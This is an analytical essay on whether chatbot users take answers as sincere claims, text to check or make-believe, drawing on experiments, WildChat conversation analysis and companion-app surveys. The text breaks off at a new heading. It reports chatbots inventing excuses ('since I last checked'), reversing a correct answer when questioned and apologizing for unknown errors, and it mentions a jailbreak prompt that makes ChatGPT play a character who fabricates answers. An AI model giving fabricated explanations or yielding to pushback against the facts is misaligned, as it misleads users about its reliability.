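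This blind spot makes it much harder to tell how users interpret the answers. Users who take an answer as the chatbot's claim and doubt it would naturally ask the chatbot for its reasons, which Anthropic can count. But Anthropic can't see users open a textbook or phone a pharmacist, as they would if they took the answer as text to check. We would therefore expect low rates of questioning in the logs whether most users were checking elsewhere or not checking at all. Pew can see people leave a page for another source, but only in a browser, and it doesn't know why they left.

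### Paying for a fact-check

People may leave an answer unchecked because it doesn't matter much to them. In *Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?*, Buchanan and Hickman (2023) gave participants a financial reason to care. They planned to recruit 450 people in the summer of 2023. Participants were shown text written by a human or by ChatGPT and could trust it, not trust it, or pay for a fact-check.

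Economist Writing Every Day's *My new working paper with Will Hickman is up on SSRN* (2023), a post by Buchanan, explains the incentives. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether a paragraph contained errors. If they bought the fact-check, they received a smaller bonus for certain. Suppose that a correct judgment paid $1.00, a wrong one paid nothing, and the fact-check guaranteed 75 cents. A participant who wanted to earn as much as possible on average should then buy the check whenever she was less than 75% sure of her own judgment. In general, with a full bonus F and a guaranteed bonus G, she should buy it when

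her confidence < G / F

Paying to check an answer is a fairly direct sign of doubt. It measures doubt better than a survey response does, because a participant who only pretends to be skeptical loses money. But it doesn't show whether she doubts the chatbot as a speaker or doubts its answer as machine output.

Buchanan and Hickman told some participants whether a human or ChatGPT had written the text and asked the others to guess. Those who guessed trusted paragraphs more when they thought a human had written them. They may have guessed that a human wrote a paragraph because they found it convincing, rather than trusting it because they thought a human wrote it. Participants who knew the author were about equally skeptical of humans and ChatGPT, and they bought more fact-checks than those who guessed.

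The increase is surprising because it also occurred when the label named a human. Economist Writing Every Day's *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE* (2024) reports that participants who saw a label were less confident in their ability to judge the paragraph. Buchanan attributes this to people reading differently when they have to think about where a text came from. If so, researchers who find that people check more when a text is labeled "AI-written" also need to test a human label before concluding that people treat AI text as special.

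The researchers found no significant difference between how often participants paid to check the human's paragraph and how often they paid to check ChatGPT's. If participants had taken the human's paragraph as a claim and ChatGPT's as raw text, we would expect them to check ChatGPT's more often, so the result is some evidence against a sharp divide. But the setting was unusual. Participants had no particular reason to trust an anonymous stranger, and they knew their task was to spot errors, so they may have treated everything they read as text to check. They also hadn't asked ChatGPT anything, and people may take a chatbot's reply to their own question differently from a labeled paragraph. The experiment is also from ChatGPT's first year, and Buchanan expects it to become outdated.

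### Preferring answers known to be false

People have reason to check an answer only if they care whether it is true. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) tested how much users care when the checking has already been done for them. They ran four experiments with a total of 300 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person chose between two versions of a ChatGPT response five times.

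In two of the experiments, one version of the response had true statements in bold and underlined, and false ones in grey and crossed out. The other version had the same text unmarked. The remaining two experiments used a question about a recent event that ChatGPT did not know of. One version admitted this, and the other gave a confident answer that the instructions described as false. In one experiment of each pair, participants only stated which version they preferred. In the other, they then had to judge whether a sentence from the response was true, and if they were wrong, they had to wait 30 seconds before trying again.

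| Choice | Had to judge a sentence afterwards | Participants | Share of choices for the unmarked or false version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked or unmarked text | No | 74 | 60.1% |
| Marked or unmarked text | Yes | 75 | 51% |
| Admission of ignorance or confident falsehood | No | 71 | 69.6% |
| Admission of ignorance or confident falsehood | Yes | 80 | 68.25% |

Afterwards, participants rated how important it was for ChatGPT to provide only accurate information, giving an average of 4.11 out of 5 in the third experiment and 4.8 in the fourth. In the fourth, they gave an average of 1.25 to whether ChatGPT should provide information even if it is incorrect, though more than two thirds of their choices had been for that. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare these participants to people who say they prefer healthy food and then choose junk food.

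The contrast is large enough to raise the question of how participants understood the task. The instructions asked only which response they preferred, and many may have picked the one that looked more like a proper answer. Comments on the marked text support this, since participants called it convenient for fact-checking but found the plain version neater. Some may also have rushed for the 50-cent payment, although most answered the true-or-false questions correctly. The statistical tests treat each person's five choices as if they came from five different people, so the results are less certain than they look.

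Participants also didn't believe the falsehoods. In the fourth experiment, people who had chosen the false response still judged the sentence correctly 85% of the time, so preferring a false answer doesn't mean trusting it. If anything, the result fits poorly with the view that users take chatbot statements as sincere claims, because people usually object when somebody tells them something they know to be false. It looks more like a choice between two samples of a product. But the participants hadn't asked the questions themselves and had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, so they may not have thought of ChatGPT as telling them anything. The woman with the two medicines does have something to lose, so she would be unlikely to prefer a confident falsehood about them.

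The preference for unmarked text was weaker (51% rather than 60%) when participants had to judge a sentence afterwards and the markings could save them a delay. This difference is only suggestive, because the two experiments had different participants and the researchers tested each result against an even split, not against the other. There was hardly any drop for the confident falsehoods. This may be because the instructions had already told participants that the answer was false, so they could judge the sentence without the honest version.

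### Three explanations of the gap

One explanation is that people give survey answers that sound responsible. Most users have heard that chatbots make mistakes and that they should check the answers, so they may find it a little embarrassing to say that they don't. Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous for this reason but still suspect that employees under-reported careless use. If this is the whole explanation, a user's statement that she treats answers as text to check is almost no evidence of how she takes them.

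Another is that checking takes time. Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong answer would cost the user 20 minutes. Her expected loss from not checking is one minute, so a check that takes two minutes isn't worth it. In general, if a check would reliably catch the error, it pays when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of checking

On this explanation, a user can sincerely regard every answer as unverified text and still leave most of them unchecked, because she accepts a small risk on small matters. When asked in a survey whether she checks, she may think of the important cases. This fits the Reuters Institute's finding that many people say they verify answers about health and politics. It does not explain why some lawyers have filed citations invented by a chatbot without looking them up, since they risked consequences far worse than the effort of a search.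 The explanation also doesn't favor either reading, because a user who takes answers as claims but doubts the speaker would weigh the risk in the same way.

The remaining explanation is that people interpret answers differently when they reflect on them than when they use them. A survey question makes the user think about the technology, and she sincerely answers that a chatbot only produces text, which may be wrong. An hour later she reads "Yes, you can take these together" and takes it as a claim that she can, as she would with almost any sentence addressed to her. She holds the text-to-check reading on reflection but uses the claim reading out of habit. Of the three explanations, this is the only one in which her interpretation changes.

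Buchanan and Hickman's result gives it some support. Participants who saw the label bought more fact-checks, even though it didn't make them cheaper or the bonus larger, so what people have in mind as they read affects whether they check. But a label with a human's name had the same effect, so the label may have made readers more suspicious in general without changing what kind of thing they took the text to be.

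### Testing the explanations

The three explanations can all be true at once, and the existing studies can't separate them because they measured stated and actual checking in different people. To separate them, researchers would have to measure both in the same users, with their consent, and change one thing at a time. The table gives the main effect each explanation predicts.

| Change | Approved answers | Cost of checking | Considered and habitual construal differ |
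| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell users, before the survey, that researchers will compare their answers with their logs | Reported checking falls | Little change | Little change, if users sincerely believe they check |
| Cut the time a check takes from a minute to a second | Little change | Actual checking rises | Little change |
| Remind users, as they read, that a program generated the answer | Little change | Little change | Actual checking rises |

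A new "check this" button would itself act as a reminder, so every user should have the same button, and only the time it takes should vary. A reminder could also make people check more because they think the answer is less accurate, without changing whether they take it as a sincere claim. Researchers could test this by asking users to estimate the chance that each answer is right. If the reminder increased checking but left those estimates unchanged, a lower opinion of the chatbot's accuracy could not explain the increase.

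Even if users never checked a chatbot's answers, that would not show that they take them as claims. People rarely redo a calculator's sums, and a user who has had a hundred good answers from a chatbot may trust it in the same way.

The reminder experiment therefore needs the same control as the Oslo experiment, a reference database with the same stated accuracy. The database's reminder would say that a program had retrieved the answer. If both reminders increased checking equally, they probably only made people pay attention. If the chatbot reminder had a much larger effect, that would suggest that users had not been treating the chatbot's answers as instrument readings until something made them think about where the answers came from.

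## How users respond in real conversations when a chatbot is wrong

If users habitually take a chatbot's answers as claims, regardless of what they say in surveys, they should be most likely to show it when an answer turns out to be wrong. People adjust or replace a faulty instrument, reproach a speaker who told them something false, and laugh off a mistake in a game. Suppose the woman with the two medicines reads in the leaflet that she must not combine them, then returns to the chatbot. She might type in the correct information, ask why it told her otherwise, or close the window. Her reaction suggests how she took the answer, without a researcher having prompted her to think about it.

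A user who types "that's wrong" may be contradicting a speaker or just adjusting a device, like someone turning the dial on a crackling radio. The message is an ambiguous clue because the only way to adjust a chatbot is to write to it, so the user would type the same words in either case.

### A million logged conversations

Much of the public evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations. The Allen Institute for AI gathered them between April 2023 and spring 2024 by offering free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to record what people typed. About three quarters of the conversations were with GPT-3.5 and the rest were with GPT-4. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) points out that WildChat reflects real needs better than a similar collection from a website where people compare models.

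*WildReward* (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 messages that users had sent after receiving an answer. The model classified 17% as negative feedback (such as pointing out an error), 1% as positive and 82% as neither. The negative category ranges from mild corrections to "you lied to me", and it includes objections to refusals that the researchers considered correct.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites a random sample of 1,000 WildChat prompts, of which 61.9% asked for assistance or creative writing and only 6.3% for factual information. Gershon (2023), in *Bullshit Genres*, suggests that people treat ChatGPT as a "genre machine" that fills in familiar forms such as wedding vows and court filings. Someone who rejects a draft of her wedding vows is not accusing the chatbot of saying something false. No published count appears to separate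 corrections from accusations of lying or demands for an apology, so the evidence about the latter two comes from close reading of a few conversations.

### How Erdal chose his conversations

Erdal's (2025) master's thesis in linguistics, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, examined how WildChat users hold a chatbot to account for its errors. Erdal used conversation analysis, a method for inferring what people are doing from how each message responds to the one before.

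He started with 990,372 conversations and kept the 97,729 that were in English and had at least six messages, no computer code and few messages flagged as toxic. Then he searched for user messages that began with words like "no" or "actually", or that had a word like "wrong" or "false" in the first sentence. He read several hundred of the 13,055 matches, looking for conversations in which the user kept pursuing an identifiable error over several messages, but found only four. He found a fifth by browsing.

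In these conversations, the chatbot tended to apologize when the user objected, so Erdal narrowed the collection further, to 45,467 conversations, and searched for two apologies in a row. He found 1,937 passages in 1,784 conversations. He inspected 161 passages and found 19 more suitable conversations, for a total of 24. He then analyzed in detail the six he thought were most informative.

If the 161 passages were typical, about one in 200 of the conversations he searched contained a drawn-out dispute of this kind. The search would have missed any dispute in which the chatbot didn't apologize twice. The sample also includes only users who kept objecting, so it leaves out anyone who treated a wrong answer as a faulty reading and tried another source after sending one more message or none. The six conversations therefore show how some people argue with chatbots, but they can't be used to estimate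 how many people do.

### Four responses to an error

One of the four practices Erdal describes is contradicting the chatbot, which conversation analysts call "counterinforming". A user who had asked about the asteroid Perdix replied, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" Another user asked for a paragraph on the case of Nancy B., a Canadian patient who won the right to have her respirator disconnected. ChatGPT wrote that she had been the victim of a forced sterilization. The user repeated the name of the case, got much the same story, left without comment and opened a new chat 29 seconds later. This time ChatGPT wrote that Nancy B. was a teenager whose parents refused her blood transfusions. The user briefly corrected this twice, then pasted in about 175 words that match a law journal article, and ChatGPT wrote an accurate paragraph.

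Users also ask for information they already have. One user was looking for ancient texts about the laurels given to Olympic athletes. ChatGPT quoted a line from the Greek writer Pausanias and linked to a web page, but the user could not find the line there. The user then asked ChatGPT for the full passage, although the page contained it. Erdal interprets the request as a test. ChatGPT produced a longer version of the same wrong quotation, and the user left.

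The third practice is to suggest an explanation for the error and ask the chatbot to confirm it. The Perdix user asked, "did you hallucinate?" ChatGPT answered that it could not, because it did not experience sensations as humans do. The user replied that AI hallucination was well known. In another conversation, ChatGPT gave a series of web addresses for downloading software, none of which worked, and the user asked, "Are these fake websites you made?"

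Finally, users complain. When ChatGPT confirmed that the websites were fake, the user wrote, "Dick move dude." Another user wrote, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister," after receiving three dead links to a laptop maker's support page.

### Part instrument, part accountable party

Erdal concludes that some users treat chatbots as "socioinstruments", imperfect tools that are still answerable for what they do. The laptop user calls ChatGPT both "a robot", a thing someone can have, and "mister", a way to address a man. The Perdix user knew that such systems are unreliable, but still asked this one to explain itself and then disputed its explanation.

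The term describes a mixture of behavior, but it doesn't establish whether users took the chatbot's statements as sincere claims. Much of what these users did makes sense as adjusting a device that takes instructions in English. Pasting in 175 words about Nancy B. is much like loading the right data. Even "did you hallucinate?" could be a request for a diagnosis, like reading a car's error code.

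Messages that do nothing to improve the next answer are better evidence that the user is addressing a speaker than messages that do. After the first dead link, the laptop user quoted the error message and added, "I think that link is wrong." The link did not work, so "I think" was probably politeness. A user asking about a hymn rejected two wrong titles without giving the right one, then typed the right title in capitals. Erdal sees this as the user holding the chatbot responsible for knowing better. But ChatGPT's answers were only 10 to 15 seconds apart, so the user may have been in a hurry.

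The conversation about fake websites can also be read as pretense. The user had opened with a "jailbreak", a prompt meant to get around a model's restrictions. In it, the user told ChatGPT to play a self-aware character with an edgy personality who must make up answers when it doesn't know them. From then on, the user responded only to that character. "Dick move dude" could therefore be part of the pretense, like a player cursing a treacherous ally in a game. Still, the user wanted working software, so they weren't pretending just for fun.

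### Apologies as feedback

Chatbots tend to respond to criticism as a person would. After the laptop user's complaint, ChatGPT apologized and wrote that the link may have changed "since I last checked", though it had never checked any link. Its confession about the fake websites was equally baseless, since it had not set out to deceive anyone. Erdal calls this "performative accountability", in which the reply has the form of an explanation but the model has no memory of why it produced the earlier text. When the Nancy B. user removed a remaining error by simply asking for a version without her family, the reply contained no apology.

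Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, argue that chatbots handle conversational trouble by using people's feedback, without understanding what went wrong. In an example that Erdal reproduces from their article, a user asks ChatGPT whether 9791 is a prime number, and ChatGPT wrongly says no. When the user asks whether it is sure, it apologizes and changes its answer to yes. The user then asks whether it is sure now, and it apologizes again and goes back to no.

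A chatbot may apologize even when a complaint has no basis. Magnus and colleagues describe a user who began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and that the user's trust was important to it, although it had no information yet about what the answer was.

According to Erdal, such replies can strengthen the impression that the chatbot is answerable. Anyone who pressed ELIZA to explain itself would soon have exposed its limits, but a current chatbot replies as a competent and responsible speaker might. A user who half-jokingly scolds it gets a serious apology, and may be more serious the next time.

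This is plausible, but the six conversations provide little evidence for it. Only the user with the fake websites clearly accepted an invented reason. The laptop user ignored one, and the Perdix user argued with several. An experiment could test this by giving every user the same wrong answer, then randomly assigning them either a plain correction or an apology and an explanation. It would then compare how the two groups respond to the next error.

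If apologies influence users, a user's first message after an error is better evidence of how they took the answer than their later messages. The table compares users' early and later responses in the six conversations.

| What ChatGPT got wrong | Early response | Later response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The asteroid's number | Suggests the right number | Asks why it gave the wrong one and whether it hallucinated |
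| The facts of the Nancy B. case | Repeats the name of the case, then starts a new chat | Corrects it three times, then thanks it |
| A hymn's title and lyrics | Says it is the wrong song | Gives the title in capitals, then asks for the lyrics |
| A quotation from Pausanias | Reports that the line is not on the page | Asks for the whole passage, then leaves |
| Links to download software | Reports that they do not work | Asks whether they are fake, then rebukes it |
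| Links to a laptop support page | Reports the error message | Complains that a robot should have made life easier |

All six users started by correcting the chatbot, repeating a request or reporting a problem, and any reproach came later. Apologies may have encouraged the reproaches, but people also correct each other before they lose patience. The conversations can't show which explanation is right, particularly since Erdal found most of his sample by searching for apologies.

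Magnus and colleagues find chatbot apologies harder to explain as make-believe than chatbot assertions. A user can learn about the world by pretending that a chatbot asserts things, but if she pretends that it is sorry, she learns only about an imaginary character. So a user who was playing along just to get information would have no reason to demand an apology. She would have a reason if chatbots apologized only for real mistakes, and more profusely for serious ones, because she could then learn something about the answer from the apology.

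### Garfinkel's alternative to delusion

Weizenbaum feared that people who demand reasons from a program believe someone is there. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel explained these demands differently. He founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make sense of each other in everyday life, and he worked with ELIZA in 1967 and 1968 and with a similar program, LYRIC, in 1969. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář et al., 2023) reconstructs this research, most of it unpublished, from his archive.

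Garfinkel held that people can converse only because they assume by default that the other party is competent, follows the same rules and assumes the same of them. He called these assumptions "Trust Conditions", but they differ from testimonial trust, since a person can assume that a reply makes sense without believing it. When ELIZA produced a vague question, the user looked for a connection to what she had just typed, found one and built on it. On this view, she need not have been deluded, because she was using the skills she uses in every conversation to make sense of a program that contributed very little.

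Garfinkel's earlier experiments had similar results. In one, participants thought they were trying a new form of psychotherapy and asked an unseen adviser yes-or-no questions about their personal lives. The answers were random, but participants found them meaningful and often explained what they thought the adviser meant.

However, those participants thought a person was answering. The experiment shows how little the other side needs to contribute to a conversation, but it doesn't show that people treat a reply the same way when they know a program produced it. The Perdix user is a better example because they addressed ChatGPT as "ai like you" and still asked it for reasons.

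If Garfinkel is right, people can reproach a chatbot without having a view on whether it is a speaker, and without imagining that it is one. His account therefore differs from both Mallory's and Weizenbaum's. A user who asks "why did you say that?" is, at least for the moment, treating the answer as something the system said, but her question is weak evidence of what she would conclude if she thought about it.

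These default assumptions can also break down. Garfinkel wrote scripts that he could deliberately disrupt, because disruptions reveal what people take for granted. Eisenmann and colleagues note that people don't try to repair a conversation forever, and may stop treating the other party as competent after several failures. The Pausanias user seems to have done so. A chatbot that apologizes and tries again may delay this for other users.

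### Complaints and swearing at a printer

Erdal distinguishes scolding a chatbot from swearing at a printer because people who scold a machine do not necessarily expect a relevant reply, whereas a chatbot always gives one. But a user can expect a reply to her complaint without thinking that the chatbot's original answer was a claim.

We learn more from the content of a complaint. The laptop user objected to wasted effort, which is also a reasonable complaint about a printer. This user also seems to have thought that ChatGPT could look up a page on the manufacturer's website, which it could not. Someone who expected a tool to search the web and finds that it can't has a complaint about the product. Misunderstandings about chatbots are common in these logs. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* identified misunderstandings in 450 of the 754 programming conversations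 it analyzed.

Erdal also mentions Kim Kardashian, who told an interviewer that she used ChatGPT in her law studies and yelled at it for making her fail tests. She was blaming the system for an outcome, as people do when they say "you made me late" to a car. Two questions from the six conversations are harder to compare to shouting at a machine. "Are these fake websites you made?" raises the possibility of dishonesty, and "why did you say 11195?" asks for a reason, whereas people say that a clock "says" half past five but don't ask it why. These questions are the best evidence in the conversations for the claim reading, although the first came from the user who had set up a character.

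Erdal's filters probably removed many of the outbursts most like swearing at a printer. He excluded conversations with many toxic messages, and his second search required the user's messages around the error to contain no flagged language. The remaining complaints may therefore make users seem more inclined to reason with the chatbot than they generally are. The fact that all the complaints were addressed to the chatbot also doesn't show that users held the system responsible rather than the company, since they had nowhere else to type them.

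### Errors that nobody mentions

All six users either already knew the right answer or could see that something had failed, so none of them still trusted ChatGPT on the disputed point when they objected. Like Anthropic's logs, WildChat doesn't show whether users who say nothing believed the answer or checked it elsewhere, and Erdal couldn't ask them.

The conversations are also old. Five of the six used GPT-3.5 and took place when ChatGPT had been public for less than a year. Current systems can usually search the web, so they should produce fewer dead links, and their users have had longer to learn what to expect. Researchers could look for the same practices in a larger collection that the Allen Institute has since released, which has 4.8 million conversations and includes newer models such as GPT-4o. WildChat's chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, so a complaint could not affect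 later ones. A user whose chatbot has such a memory has a practical reason to complain, even if she thinks of it purely as a tool.

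## Companion and role-play users and the evidence for pretense

Only one of the six WildChat users, the one with the fake websites, had a character to play along with, and that user had to invent it. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are built around characters. Users pick or design a companion, and on Replika they also choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. These users should be the most likely to take a chatbot's statements as make-believe.

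Suppose the woman with the two medicines asks her companion chatbot, Sam, about the pills, and Sam replies, "I missed you today! And yes, you can take those together." The first sentence is part of a story about Sam, but the second is a claim about her pills that is true or false whatever she imagines about Sam. She could be pretending that Sam missed her and still believe that the pills are safe together. Most of the evidence that people pretend with companions concerns sentences like "I missed you today!"

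### Companions as fictional characters

The philosophers Joel Krueger and Tom Roberts, who share Mallory's view that talking to chatbots is make-believe, ask what users imagine a chatbot is doing between conversations. Sitcom viewers assume that the characters have gone on holiday and changed jobs since the last episode. Krueger and Roberts propose that the more a user imagines a chatbot having an ongoing life like this, the more emotionally invested she becomes. As in Magnus and colleagues' account, the pretense can be unreflective. The user acts as if something she knows to be false were true, like someone who says "you're welcome" to a supermarket checkout machine.

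The paper is based on news reports and published interviews, with no new data. Its best case for pretense is the musician Holly Herndon, who made an album with a neural network called Spawn. She describes Spawn as a member of the ensemble but also says that it isn't conscious yet. It is harder to tell whether the Replika users who were distraught when the company removed erotic role-play were pretending. One married man said that his relationship with his Replika was as real as the one with his wife. He may have meant only that his feelings were real, but someone who believed his Replika was a real partner would say the same thing.

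A writer for Quillette (2024) describes returning to a virtual friend, Hope, after ignoring her for years. The writer found it convenient that Hope had not met someone new or started a family. So people can enjoy talking to a character without imagining it has a life of its own. This doesn't refute Krueger and Roberts, since a user who neglects a virtual friend for years is probably not deeply invested.

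Roberts, of the University of Exeter, returned to the subject in *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026). According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, people often make believe that a chatbot has thoughts and experiences, as they do with traditional fictional characters. Users help create this fiction and appear in it themselves, and it mixes the real world with an imaginary one. The University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* presents this as something "a new study shows", but the paper is a philosophical argument, not a study of users.

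According to the Exeter release, the account also explains why people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory and don't worry about it being lonely between conversations. This is compatible with the earlier idea that invested users imagine the chatbot's life between conversations, because a viewer can imagine a sitcom character spending the week alone without feeling obliged to call. But if the account fits both users who imagine what their companion does between conversations and users who never think about it, neither kind of user is evidence for it.

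In *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, another philosophical paper, Friend and Goffin (2025) assess make-believe accounts of chatbots that imitate empathy. They think these accounts offer some insight into how people interact with chatbots, but argue that the accounts don't resolve ethical concerns such as emotional dependency, exploitation and delusion. One reason to agree is that the woman could know that Sam is a character and still come to depend on Sam.

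### Users who say they are pretending

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, also treat chatbots as fictional characters. They collected no data either, but they quote users from earlier research and journalism describing their own attitudes to chatbots. One user of a chatbot that imitated a dead person said, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him." A woman with a chatbot partner compared the relationship to reading romance novels, which people enjoy while knowing they aren't true. Another woman, Rosanna Ramos, knew her partner was an AI but "sometimes" pretended he was real.

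These quotes show that some users pretend and can say so, but not how many, because Voinea and colleagues chose them to illustrate the theory. The first user is also a special case, since anyone who talks to an imitation of a dead person has an unusually clear reason to know that the person isn't there.

Pretense is easiest to recognize when users set it up explicitly. *Interrogating AI* (2024), a study of playful exchanges with ChatGPT, found 44 posts in which users asked it to imitate someone or something. One user asked it to play a mean girl, then told her she was surely a good person deep down. ChatGPT replied that she didn't need the user's approval. The user had just assigned the role, so they are unlikely to have taken the reply as a sincere claim by ChatGPT.

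Most conversations don't begin with a request to role-play. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), which analyzes chatbots as literary characters, distinguishes explicit role-play from most of its cases, in which users did not experience the conversation as role-play. Krueger and Roberts could reply that these users were pretending without noticing. But on their account, users who pretend must still know that what they act on is false, so researchers can at least ask them what they believe.

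### What Replika users believe

In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users and interviewed 15 from each group. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The researchers recruited some of them through online groups for each chatbot's users, so the results may not hold for casual users.

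About half of the Replika interviewees thought their companion's humanlike qualities were genuine. The others were ambivalent. One man described himself as married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her, but said he was "not ready" to believe she really had thoughts and emotions.

If pretending requires knowing that something is false, the half who believed in those qualities were not pretending about them. That is only seven or eight people, but it counts against the idea that make-believe explains companion use in general. The ambivalent half are more likely to have been pretending, though being unsure whether a companion has feelings is different from knowing that it doesn't.

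Most interviewees said that conversations felt real at the time, but that they recognized on reflection that this was impossible. A reader absorbed in a novel might say the same, but so might someone who believes a companion out of habit and corrects herself afterwards. The same difficulty arose with people who say they check a chatbot's answers and then don't.

Manoli and colleagues do not report asking whether companions mean what they say, but two of their interviewees made relevant remarks. One, a 43-year-old man, said that he could be completely honest with AI companions because there are no social masks, and added, "They're also honest." Read literally, his remark means that companions say what they believe, but he may have meant only that they don't play social games.

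The other was a 40-year-old woman whose Replika had once produced a message about sexualized violence that gave her nightmares. She said that when Replikas say something hurtful, she remembers that "this is not them" but comes from programming they don't control. This could suggest that she takes their other statements as sincere, because it sounds like an excuse for a friend who didn't mean what they said. But it also fits pretense, since fans of a television series complain that a line is out of character while knowing that the character never meant anything.

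The interviews are also a check on the Exeter claim about wiping memories. The woman who excused her Replika's hurtful messages felt obliged to back up his chat at least once a month. A ChatGPT user who doubted that the chatbot was alive would still hesitate to delete the app because it would feel like "killing it". Neuroscience News therefore overstates the case when it says that users "suffer zero moral guilt" over resetting a chatbot. However, this reluctance doesn't prove that users believe the chatbot is alive, since some people can't throw away a childhood toy even though they know it isn't alive.

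One woman's behavior suggested both that she took her Replika's words as sincere and that she was pretending. When it told her he wanted to go on vacation for a week or two, she was heartbroken and begged him to forgive her, as if she had hurt someone. She then erased the conversation from his memory, much as a player might reload a game after a bad turn.

### Surveys of teenagers

According to Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025), Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media for young people, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 teenagers about AI companions, which it described as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you ...".

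The resulting report, Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), found that 46% use or view companions as a tool or program. Another option, or set of options, covered social uses, which 33% chose. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* gives the breakdown:

| Social use | Share of all teenagers |
| --- | --- |
| Conversation or social practice | 18% |
| Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
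| Role-playing or imaginative scenarios | 12% |
| Friend or best friend | 9% |
| Romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% |

Teenagers could give more than one answer: 46% regarded companions as a tool or program, 33% used them socially, and a third chose none of these uses. Since only 67% chose any of them, at least 12% must have chosen both (46 + 33 − 67), which is at least about a third of those who use companions socially.

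Pretense would explain this combination well. A teenager who plays at having a friend can say without contradiction that the friend is a program. But someone can practice a difficult conversation with a program without imagining a friend. Only 12% chose role-playing, the one option that clearly describes make-believe. The survey also found that a third of teenagers had chosen a companion over a person for a serious conversation, according to the organization's summary. The problems they discussed were presumably real, even if they may have been pretending about who was listening.

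The survey also asked whether teenagers trust companions' information and advice, which is closer to the sentence about the pills. Half don't trust it, 27% trust it somewhat and 23% trust it, with 13- and 14-year-olds more trusting than older teenagers. Distrust doesn't show that they took the advice as part of a story. It would be more useful to know whether those who use companions as friends trust what they are told more or less than those who use them as tools.

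### Believing what a character says about the world

People often learn facts from fiction. Voinea and colleagues give the example of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. Prince Myshkin's epilepsy is true only in the novel, but nineteenth-century Russians really wore the clothes it describes. A reader can believe the novel's descriptions of clothes while knowing that Myshkin never existed. Likewise, the woman can know that Sam is not a person and still believe what Sam tells her about the pills. So when users say their companion isn't real, they provide evidence about how they interpret "I missed you" but very little about how they interpret "you can take those together."

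Strong emotions also don't show whether a user believes a chatbot or is pretending. Mallory's theatergoer cries without believing that the play is real, and the woman may likewise be delighted when Sam says "I missed you" without thinking that Sam missed her. But she would also be delighted if she believed it.

Some chatbot statements are hard to classify as either pretense or sincere claims. Voinea and colleagues discuss Ayrin, a woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. ChatGPT added that Leo had two other lovers, which was plainly part of the story because there was nothing outside it to check. But *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* recounts that when a journalist asked Bing's chatbot who had trained it, the chatbot named Alice, Bob and Carol. A user could take that as a character's backstory or as information about Microsoft's staff.

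A novelist can follow familiar conventions about what to invent, but a companion app mixes invented and factual statements in the same chat window. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction. The window looks like the ones people use to message friends, and it has no equivalent of a novel's chapter headings to mark where the story starts and stops. Character.AI warns users that "everything Characters say is made up", but that can't be literally true, since a character may say that Paris is the capital of France. Users who notice this may conclude that the warning covers only the characters' lives, and so ignore it when a character talks about medicines.

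Roberts worries that friendly characters will persuade users of falsehoods about the real world. The closest evidence comes from the survey by Manoli and colleagues, which measured two kinds of trust. Affective trust concerns the relationship, such as whether users would admit their worst mistakes to the chatbot. Cognitive trust concerns the chatbot's performance, such as whether users would take its advice about school and work.

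| Average rating | Replika users | ChatGPT users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Love | 6.61 | 2.44 |
| Affective trust | 5.74 | 4.03 |
| Cognitive trust | 4.56 | 4.49 |

Replika users loved their chatbot far more than ChatGPT users did and trusted it more as a confidant, but they did not trust its performance significantly more. This suggests that people can feel affection for a character without being more confident in its advice. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that a video presenting chatbots as caring friends did not make people agree with more of a chatbot's answers.

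One weakness of this comparison is that ChatGPT is built for practical tasks and Replika for companionship, so ChatGPT may well give better advice about school and work. If it does, equal trust would mean that Replika users trust their chatbot more than its accuracy justifies, perhaps because they are fond of it. They also don't use it only for stories. When participants ranked 16 possible roles for their chatbot, Replika users put "friend" highest on average and "advisor" second. The list included "toy" and "human" but not "fictional character", so anyone who saw Replika that way could only choose "other".

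Reports of serious harm don't necessarily show that users confuse the story with reality. Voinea and colleagues mention two people who died by suicide after conversations with companions, and a man whose companion encouraged his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. They compare these cases to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. People linked its publication in 1774 to suicides among young men, but readers could identify with Werther without thinking that he existed. A character can therefore influence what people do even if they believe nothing false about it. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) also notes that the man who planned to kill the Queen had the motive before his relationship with the chatbot. Encouragement is not a factual statement, so acting on it doesn't show that he believed anything the chatbot claimed.

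An experiment could test whether users' affection for a companion affects what they believe by showing them the same sentence about a medicine, either as a message from their companion or as a plain notice from the app. If they believed the companion more, their feelings about the character would be influencing their beliefs about the world. If they believed it less, they might be treating the sentence as part of the story. Equal belief would suggest that they keep those feelings separate from their factual beliefs, provided they also checked both versions equally often.

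"I missed you" needs a different test. Researchers could tell users that the app sends this message to everyone on a schedule. Users who had been pretending might be disappointed, as a child is when someone interrupts a game, but they would have no reason to accuse Sam of lying.

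## Professionals who submitted invented citations as fact

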